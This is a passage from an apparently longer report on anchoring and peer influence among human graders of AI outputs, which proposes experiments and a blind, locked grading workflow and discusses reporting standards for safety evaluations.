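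A controlled experiment by Scholer and colleagues, cited by Thomas and colleagues, found the opposite effect. They varied the quality of the first twenty documents each judge saw, then compared how the judges labelled the next 28. Judges who started with good documents gave labels about 0.3 points lower on a four-point scale than those who started with poor ones. Twenty good documents in a row may have raised the judges' standards, while a single label is more likely to serve as a starting point for the next one. Strack and Mussweiler found a similar contrast between one object and the next.

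Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, looked for carry-over between decisions in 26,174 decisions by 117 people who reviewed applications to a US graduate programme. The number of decisions since a reviewer last accepted someone had a correlation of −0.25 with acceptance in the next decision, so an acceptance was less likely after a long run of rejections. In a second data set, where 90 online workers read product reviews and said whether each product interested them, the correlation was −0.22.

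However, this correlation would be negative even if no decision influenced another, because strict reviewers have both longer runs of rejections and fewer acceptances. Suppose one reviewer accepts half of all applicants at random and another accepts a tenth at random. The first averages one rejection between acceptances and the second averages nine. If both make the same number of decisions, the correlation across their pooled decisions is −0.22, the same as in the product data. The reviewers in the admissions study could also read applications in any order, so weak applications may have come in batches.

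Echterhoff and colleagues also trained a model to choose which product review a worker should see next, based on the worker's earlier decisions. With the better of two versions, the correlation shrank from −0.22 to −0.15, and workers agreed with the "correct" answers 7 percentage points more often than when the order was random. Alternating between strong and weak reviews raised agreement by 3 points. However, an answer counted as correct if it matched whether the reviewer had liked the product. Someone may have no interest in a book that its reviewer loved, so better agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

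If a grader's score on one item affects her score on the next, a colleague's influence could spread to items the colleague never scored. Suppose the colleague's score is 4 points higher than hers, she moves a fifth of the way towards it, and a tenth of any change in one score carries over to the next. Her grade rises by 0.8 points on the first item and 0.08 on the second. The second effect is too small to matter in one grade, but an experiment that shows graders a colleague's score on alternate items should allow for it.

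### The slow raters who moved most

In Santhanam and colleagues' chatbot study, slower workers seemed to move more toward the reference score of 100 than faster workers did, the opposite of what we would expect if hurry makes people copy. The faster workers' ratings were already high, which left them less room to move, but this does not explain the difference, because the slower workers moved 55% of their distance to 100 and the faster ones moved 6%.

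Perhaps the slower workers read the reference and used its score to work out how the scale was meant to be used, while the faster ones ignored it. A score can only influence graders who look at it, so beyond a certain point a heavier workload might reduce influence by making graders skip anything they don't need to read.

The result is weak evidence for this or any other explanation, partly because the groups were so small. Santhanam and colleagues also randomised only who saw the reference, while the workers decided how long to spend. A slow worker could be careful, unsure of the task, less fluent in English or busy with something else, and any of these could change how much a number influences her. The slow workers gave much lower ratings than the fast ones even when neither group saw a reference, so the two groups evidently differed from the start.

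The reference may also have changed which workers counted as slow. It gave workers more to read, so someone who would have been among the faster workers without it could have been among the slower ones with it. If so, slow workers who saw the reference and slow workers who didn't are no longer similar groups, even though the original assignment was random. Researchers can only learn the effect of time spent by setting that time themselves.

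### An experiment that separates difficulty from workload

A team could run a factorial experiment on the kind of mathematical proofs that graders already score from 0 to 7. The experiment would randomly vary the score a grader sees, the difficulty of the proof and the number of proofs to grade per hour, and would test every combination of them.

Graders would see a high score on a third of the items, a low score about 4 points below it on another third, and no score on the rest. To vary difficulty without changing the proof, the team could give half of the graders a reference solution with no score attached. This would change only how much a grader has to work out for herself, whereas a harder proof might also be longer or worse written.

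Setting the workload takes more care, because a fixed number of minutes per item would again leave graders most rushed on the hardest ones. Suppose a pilot shows that grading an item takes 5 minutes with a reference solution and 15 without. In a relaxed session, graders would have exactly those times and would grade 12 items in two hours, six of each type. In a hurried session, they would have half the time for every item and would grade 24 in the same two hours. Graders would then be equally rushed on hard and easy items.

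Each grader would do two relaxed sessions and one hurried one, in random order and on different days. The sessions should start at the same hour, because the Bing judges' scores varied a lot with the time of day. When time runs out, graders should have to enter a score. If they could skip items, those in the hurried sessions would probably skip the ones they found hardest, and the remaining items would make hurrying look harmless.

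The analysis starts with the *pull* for each combination of difficulty and pace. The pull is the average score graders give when they see a high score minus the average they give when they see a low one. The table shows invented results, with the anchoring index in brackets.

| | 6 items an hour | 12 items an hour |
|---|---|---|
| With a reference solution | 0.4 points (0.10) | 0.6 points (0.15) |
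| Without a reference solution | 0.8 points (0.20) | 1.6 points (0.40) |

A model describes all four numbers with one equation:

pull = b₀ + b₁ × hard + b₂ × fast + b₃ × hard × fast

Here "hard" is 1 if the grader has no reference solution and 0 otherwise, and "fast" is 1 in a hurried session and 0 otherwise. The pull on easy, unhurried items is b₀, or 0.4 points in the example. The other three coefficients are *interactions* because each measures how something else changes the effect of the seen score.

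- b₁ is the extra pull on hard items when graders have enough time: 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If this is the only interaction above zero, graders defer because they can't judge the item, and more time would not help.
- b₂ is the extra pull of working fast on easy items: 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. If this is the only one, hurry alone makes people copy. A negative value would fit the chatbot raters, whose slower members moved most.
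- b₃ is the pull left over when an item is both hard and hurried: 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. If this is the only one, graders can resist a seen score on hard items as long as they have time, and a busy team should take the time from its easy items.

The items without a seen score are essential because they show how difficulty and hurry affect scores on their own. If some of the proofs also have a trusted score, the team can use these items to estimate the graders' error variance in each combination of difficulty and hurry, and then calculate the best weight to give a visible score. Suppose the error variance is 1 on easy, unhurried items and 4 on hard, hurried ones. If the visible score came from an unhurried colleague with a reference solution, the best weight on a hard, hurried item would be 0.8. An index of 0.40 would then mean that graders were following their colleague too little,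 even though the colleague's influence had quadrupled.

Under the earlier assumptions for a half-point difference, and with 48 items per grader, a team would need about 29 graders to detect b₁ or b₂ as an average difference across both levels of the other factor. Detecting a b₃ of the same size would take 16 times as many scores as detecting a simple average effect, or about 116 graders working six hours each. Few teams could find that many people who can grade proofs. A smaller team could test difficulty alone by leaving out the hurried sessions, or test pace alone by giving everyone the reference solution.

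## Grading workflows that keep scores independent

A team can prevent most peer influence by keeping other people's scores off a grader's screen until she has entered her own. Hiding scores doesn't correct a rubric that misleads everyone, though, and it leaves the team with more disagreements to settle. A full workflow therefore begins before anyone grades an item and ends with the published results:

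1. Train graders on practice items that are not in the test set.
2. Assign items to graders at random, and randomise their order.
3. Hide the scores of other graders and of any autograder.
4. Lock each private score, with a short reason for it.
5. Reveal other scores only after that.
6. Store any revised score separately from the private one.
7. Send items with a large gap to a third grader who sees neither score.
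8. Report results from both the private and the final scores.

No trial seems to have tested the whole sequence on AI outputs. Experiments support hiding scores, but most of the other steps rest on practice in other fields, on arithmetic or on common sense.

### Before grading starts

Without training, some graders will misread the rubric or use its scale in their own way. Training should use practice items from outside the test set, because graders usually see the expert score after each item and can no longer score that item independently.

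School testing companies train scorers this way on a large scale. Scorers for Florida's state writing test trained for three days, according to Buros' *Report on the Scoring of the FCAT Writing Assessment*. They then had to pass a qualifying test on essays that a panel of experienced scorers had already graded. With a qualifying test, a team can turn away people who don't understand the rubric before they affect any results.

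Trained graders may still disagree. In *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, doctors reviewed medical reports on people's ability to work. They were trained to use criteria that had been tested and revised beforehand, but their agreement on the main criterion was only fair.

A team can check whether its training works by copying the design of Raczynski (2014), who randomly assigned 66 raters on a statewide writing test to train either at their own pace or in a group. All the raters then scored the same 50 essays, and Raczynski compared their scores with experts'. Comparing the raters only with each other would have been a weaker test, because people who train together can learn the same mistake. To look for mistakes in the training or the rubric, a team could also ask an expert who had no part in either to grade a few dozen items. This check is plausible but untested,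 and the expert may share the graders' mistakes.

Random assignment stops differences between graders from looking like differences between AI systems. Suppose a strict grader scores answers one point lower than a lenient grader. If the strict grader gets 70% of system A's answers and 30% of system B's, and the lenient grader gets the rest, system A will look 0.4 points worse relative to system B than it should. Random assignment makes such a large imbalance unlikely, and giving each grader an equal share of each system's answers rules it out. Randomising the grading order likewise stops the effects of tiredness, time of day and carry-over from the previous item from looking like differences between systems.

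These benefits follow from arithmetic and don't need a trial to confirm them. Graders' strictness and tiredness still affect scores, but no longer favour one system. Graders should probably change partners too, so that no two of them learn each other's habits.

### Hiding scores and locking them

Hiding existing scores from graders has the strongest evidence of any step for keeping scores independent. Medical faculty changed almost half their scores after seeing invented ones, and majorities of annotators accepted about twice as many of GPT-4's labels when they could see them. These experiments don't show that hiding scores makes the results more accurate. Whether it does depends on how good the scores are that graders would otherwise see.

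The closest real-world comparison comes from breast screening in England. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* reports that, among women attending their first screening, when the first reader had recalled a woman for tests, second readers also recalled her 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader had given an all-clear, second readers recalled about 2.3% of women either way. Second readers who could see the first decision therefore seem to have copied some recalls, but not all-clears.

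However, first readers also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% compared with 5.35%), even though a first reader has no earlier decision to see. Some of the overall difference in recalls therefore probably came from differences between the centres, which chose whether to hide the first decision. Still, recalls were also lower with blinding at the six centres that used both methods.

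The English software replaced the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered", which is a good model for a grading screen. The second grader can see that someone has scored the item but not what the score was. The screen should also hide comments, highlighted passages and running averages, which can reveal just as much as a score. Even "Entered" reveals too much if a team asks for a second opinion only when the first grader has called an answer dangerous, because the second grader can infer that judgment from the request.

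A lock on submitted scores is necessary because graders may be able to see scores that are meant to be hidden. Second readers of mammograms in England could switch off the blinding during a session, and *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes the same feature in UK reporting systems. A lock stops a grader from changing her score after seeing a colleague's. To let graders correct typing mistakes, the software could keep scores editable until the end of the session and hide other graders' scores until then.

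Each locked score should come with a sentence explaining it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) did this in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, where they judged how well three AI companies had documented their tests for chemical and biological risks. For most tests, two of the researchers worked separately through a list of reporting criteria, noting the passages in the company's report that supported each judgement and writing a brief rationale.

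Written reasons help a team tell a slip from a difference of opinion. If a grader writes "no dose given" and the dose is in the last paragraph, the team knows the grader missed it. But writing reasons takes time and may not make scores more accurate. It could also make graders more reluctant to change their minds later, and Liu and colleagues' trial was too small to rule this out.

Hiding and locking only prevent graders from passing errors to each other, not from making the same error separately.

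### After the private scores are in

The software should reveal other graders' scores after a whole batch, not after each item. A grader who sees her colleague's score fifty times in a morning will learn that he is lenient, and may start adjusting for that in scores she is supposed to give independently. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

If a grader changes a score after seeing other graders' scores, the new score should go in its own column with the time and the reason. Overwriting the private score would erase the only record of her independent judgment. The organisers of the Harvard competition also kept the first scores, and used them to award the prizes even though reviewers could revise them. With both columns, the team can also calculate the influence weight from its own data, but it should allow for the fact that people change some scores just from rereading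 an answer.

Large gaps between two graders' scores need a third opinion. Reed and colleagues settled theirs in meetings of all three authors, usually by consensus and occasionally by majority vote. This suits a small team, but the person with the deciding vote hears both arguments and knows who made them, which can influence that vote.

In *blind adjudication*, a third grader scores a disputed item seeing only the question, the answer and the rubric. Ideally, he doesn't know that two colleagues disagreed, because knowing might lead him to look for a score in the middle. Mixing disputed items into his ordinary queue hides the disagreement. Blind adjudication prevents the first two graders from influencing the third, but it won't catch an error that all three learned from the same rubric.

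It also misses any item on which the first two graders agree and are both wrong. The check on the TREC assessors had the same gap. A team could catch some of these errors by sending the third grader a random 5% of the items the first two agreed on.

### How to use the third score

Suppose, as in the earlier two-grader model, that each grader's errors have a variance of 1 and follow a bell curve. The average of two private scores has an error variance of 1/2, and the average of three has one of 1/3. If a quarter of the items go to a third grader and the team averages all three scores on those, the overall error variance is

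0.75 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.46

If the third score replaces the other two, the team has only one grader's opinion on a quarter of its items:

0.75 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625

This equals the error variance of a pair in which the second grader sees the first score and moves halfway towards it. Letting the third grader overrule the others therefore loses everything the team gained by hiding the scores, unless the third grader is clearly more accurate.

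In this model, the average of two scores is as accurate as usual even when the gap between them is large, because their errors are as likely to cancel as on any other item. A third score helps no more on these items than on randomly chosen ones. In practice, large gaps probably occur more often when an item is hard or a grader makes a mistake, and a third score helps more then.

Safety flags need a different rule, under which a flag from either grader is enough. If two independent graders each miss 20% of dangerous outputs, they will both miss 40 out of every 1,000. Having a third grader with the same miss rate settle disagreements raises that number to 104, because the first two disagree on 320 outputs and the third wrongly clears 64 of them. It also reduces false alarms from 19% to 2.8% of harmless outputs, if each grader wrongly flags 10% of them.

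Dutch breast screening shows the same trade-off. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* cites a study in which blinded pairs detected 83.1% of cancers when every disagreement led to a recall. When the researchers later had a third reader settle the disagreements, detection fell to 76% and the share of women recalled fell from 3.3% to 2.2%. A team that cares most about not missing dangers should keep every flag and use the third grader to judge how serious each one is.

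### What the workflow costs

If every item gets two gradings and 25% get a third, the average is 2.25 gradings per item, compared with 2 when the second grader can see the first score. At eight minutes per grading, 500 items take 150 hours instead of 133, plus time for training and written reasons.

The 25% is an assumption. In the model, it corresponds to sending out items whose two scores differ by more than about 1.6 points. A one-point rule would send out 48% of items and raise the average to 2.48 gradings per item. If the second grader sees the first score and moves halfway toward it, the 1.6-point rule would send out only 2% of items, so visible grading seems to require less work partly because it hides disagreements.

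The table compares the options in the same model.

| Procedure | Gradings per item | Effective number of graders |
|---|---|---|
| One grader, with a second on a random 15% of items | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| Two graders, the second moving halfway to the first score | 2 | 1.60 |
| Two graders, the second moving a fifth of the way | 2 | 1.92 |
| Two graders with hidden scores | 2 | 2.00 |
| Hidden scores, a third grader on 25%, averaging all three | 2.25 | 2.18 |
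| Hidden scores, a third grader on 25%, using only the third score there | 2.25 | 1.60 |

If graders are no easier to influence than the medical faculty, who moved about a fifth of the way, hiding scores barely improves accuracy. The main benefit is then that the agreement figures reflect independent judgments. Hiding scores costs almost nothing without the third grader, so a team that can't afford 2.25 gradings should still do it.

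The cheapest procedure in the table, grading only a random sample of items twice, is common in US state testing. Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* reports that state tests usually have 10–20% of answers scored twice. This is enough to estimate agreement, but only one grader reads a dangerous output outside the sample. With 15% of items graded twice, 176 of the 1,000 dangerous outputs would get through, compared with 40 if every item were graded twice.

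### The case for letting graders talk

If one grader has misread the rubric, a third can help outvote her but won't discover why her scores are odd. If she thinks a 5 means many omissions when it means none, a two-minute conversation will reveal the mistake, and the team can then regrade all her work. Conversation also brings up facts that a grader missed. In the example of the feverish child, the grader who gave a 2 may have overlooked a warning in the final paragraph, which her colleague can point out.

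Graders tend to find discussion useful. In *A Study of Raters' Behavior in Scoring L2 Speaking Performance*, Ahmadi used discussion to train five raters of spoken English and concluded that it helped them apply the criteria better and rate more easily, quickly and confidently. Five raters is a very small sample, and confident raters aren't necessarily accurate. Ahmadi also notes that studies of using discussion to settle disagreements have had mixed results.

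*Measuring the impact of rater negotiation in writing performance assessment* analysed 524 scores from an English placement exam on which raters discussed their disagreements. Discussion didn't make strict raters more lenient or lenient ones stricter overall, but it greatly reduced what the researchers call bias, a rater's unusual harshness or generosity towards one rubric category or test taker.

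This may not be a gain in accuracy. The statistical model uses all the raters' scores to calculate an expected score for each rater, and bias is a departure from that expected score. When two raters settle on a common score, these departures tend to shrink whether or not the score is right.

Among the pairs who judged the quality of medical care, described earlier, discussion brought partners' judgments closer together but did not bring separate pairs closer to each other. That is a reason for caution about letting graders discuss their scores. The translators who reviewed a colleague's error marks are a more hopeful case, but they never spoke to each other.

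*Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10–13% of grant proposals across the funding line. Nobody knows how many of those changes were improvements. At the US National Institutes of Health, two or three reviewers evaluate a proposal before the meeting, and the final score is the average of the whole panel's scores after the discussion. An average of twenty scores may therefore rest on only two or three careful readings.

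### Keeping the benefit of a discussion

A team can use both private scores and discussion if it keeps the scores from before and after. It can decide in advance to accept a revised score only if the grader justifies it with something anyone can check, such as a passage in the answer or a line in the rubric. The team would then accept the revised 4 from the grader who overlooked the warning. If her reason were "happy to go with my colleague", her original 2 would stand and the average would remain 3.

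The scores from before and after discussion also let the team test whether the discussion helped. A blind third grader scores a sample of the discussed items, and the team checks whether the pair's average moved closer to that score. The team should compare averages rather than individual scores. Suppose two graders give a 2 and a 6, the third gives a 5, and after discussion both graders say 4. The grader who started at 2 is now closer to the third score, but the pair's average is still 4, so the reported result hasn't improved. If both had moved to 5 because one of them found a missed fact, the average would have improved. The sample needs to be large enough, since one item proves little.

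The *Delphi method* is a more controlled way to exchange views. Experts answer privately, and an organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with the reasons for them. The experts then revise their answers privately, sometimes over several rounds. They can't tell which opinions came from senior colleagues or talk over one another.

Graders are still influenced by other people's numbers when those numbers are anonymous. The Harvard experiment was almost exactly one Delphi round with invented answers, and reviewers moved their own answers towards the invented ones. Closer agreement after three rounds therefore doesn't prove that a panel has found the right answer.

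Graders could instead see each other's reasons without the scores. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, beginners benefited from seeing evidence without a verdict. That evidence came from an AI, so the idea still needs to be tested with reasons written by human graders.

Discussion also takes more time than it seems to. If grading an item takes eight minutes and two graders discuss a disputed one for fifteen, the discussion uses thirty minutes of their combined time, compared with eight for a blind third grading. It makes sense to save discussion for a sample of disputed items early in the project, when the graders can still correct a misreading of the rubric before it affects most of their work.

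### Changing the task instead

Some teams avoid scores altogether and ask graders which of two answers is better, a method called *pairwise comparison*. Graders then have no number to start from, and it doesn't matter how strict they are. But they can copy a colleague's choice as easily as a score, so the team still has to hide each grader's choices from the others. Comparisons also take more work, since six answers to one question make 15 pairs. Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether the best answer is safe.

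Putting each criterion on its own screen may stop a score for one quality from affecting the next. The reference score in Santhanam and colleagues' chatbot study had less influence with separate screens, but the groups were small, so this is weak support. The Rwandan evaluators would have needed 66 screens per question, which would have been tedious. Grading all six answers on one criterion before moving to the next would be less so.

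Limiting session length should reduce the score drift seen among tired search judges, but that drift was small. No experiment covered here tested whether shorter sessions make people less likely to follow a colleague. Time per item probably matters more than session length for whether graders miss dangers, and shorter sessions may not increase it if the daily quota stays the same.

Dietz, a computer scientist, proposes a bigger change in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*. In many systems, an autograder scores an answer and a person corrects the score. Dietz objects that people tend to accept the score they are shown, especially under time pressure. Dietz adds that teams often feed the corrections back to the autograder as examples, so it learns from judgements it has already influenced.

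Dietz prefers independent human grading but thinks it is too demanding for people. Reducing a long answer to one number under a complex rubric is hard, and graders may interpret the rubric differently or change their criteria as they go. Dietz instead proposes that experts name the pieces of information a good answer needs, and that a language model then search the answers for them.

For the question about the feverish child, an expert might list the right dose for the child's weight and the signs that call for a hospital. The expert never sees a score, and the same list works for every answer. Two experts could write lists separately before combining them, so that neither influences the other.

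An answer can contain everything on the list and still recommend something lethal, so the experts would also need to list dangerous statements. Someone should still read a sample of answers for dangers that nobody thought to list. The model may also make the same matching error on every answer, and having more experts write the lists won't fix that.

Dietz argues for the method but reports no trial comparing its accuracy with that of independent grading. Dietz and colleagues are working on showing experts the model's matches while they write the list, so they don't have to reread similar answers. This would bring back some of the risk of anchoring, because experts would see the model's judgements before finishing their own.

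### What developers have to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a reporting standard with 28 criteria for how AI companies' model reports describe chemical and biological safety benchmarks. Three of the criteria cover human graders. For partial credit, a developer must give the graders' qualifications and affiliations, outline the grading instructions, and say whether grading was blinded and whether agreement was high. Full credit also requires the number of graders, how the developer recruited them, how many "independent graders" scored each item, how disagreements were settled, and a suitable agreement statistic.

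No criterion directly addresses whether graders could see each other's scores, and none defines "independent". Researchers use that word loosely. Rutunda and colleagues, for example, applied it to pairs of scores that doctors had already discussed. "Blinded" is just as ambiguous. In the standard's example of good reporting, it means graders didn't know whether a person or a model had written the answer, so a developer could truthfully report blinded grading even if graders saw each other's scores in a shared spreadsheet.

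In the same invented example, three graders score each question, discuss the 23% on which they differ, and drop any on which they can't reach a consensus. The example of an agreement statistic is 0.81, with no indication of whether it was calculated before or after a discussion, which could change it a great deal.

The standard still calls for far more than most developers have published. Reed and colleagues applied it to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. No evaluation in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria, even partly. Newer models have since replaced all three, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed.

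More recent official guidance is mainly about automated scoring, including autograders. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers tests scored without direct human judgement. A NIST draft, open for comment until March 2026, covers automated benchmarks.

A developer could supply the missing information in two sentences, such as these with invented figures: "Graders could not see scores from other graders or an autograder before submitting their own. Graders later revised 6% of scores, which raised agreement from 0.58 to 0.66 and the model's average score from 3.4 to 3.5."
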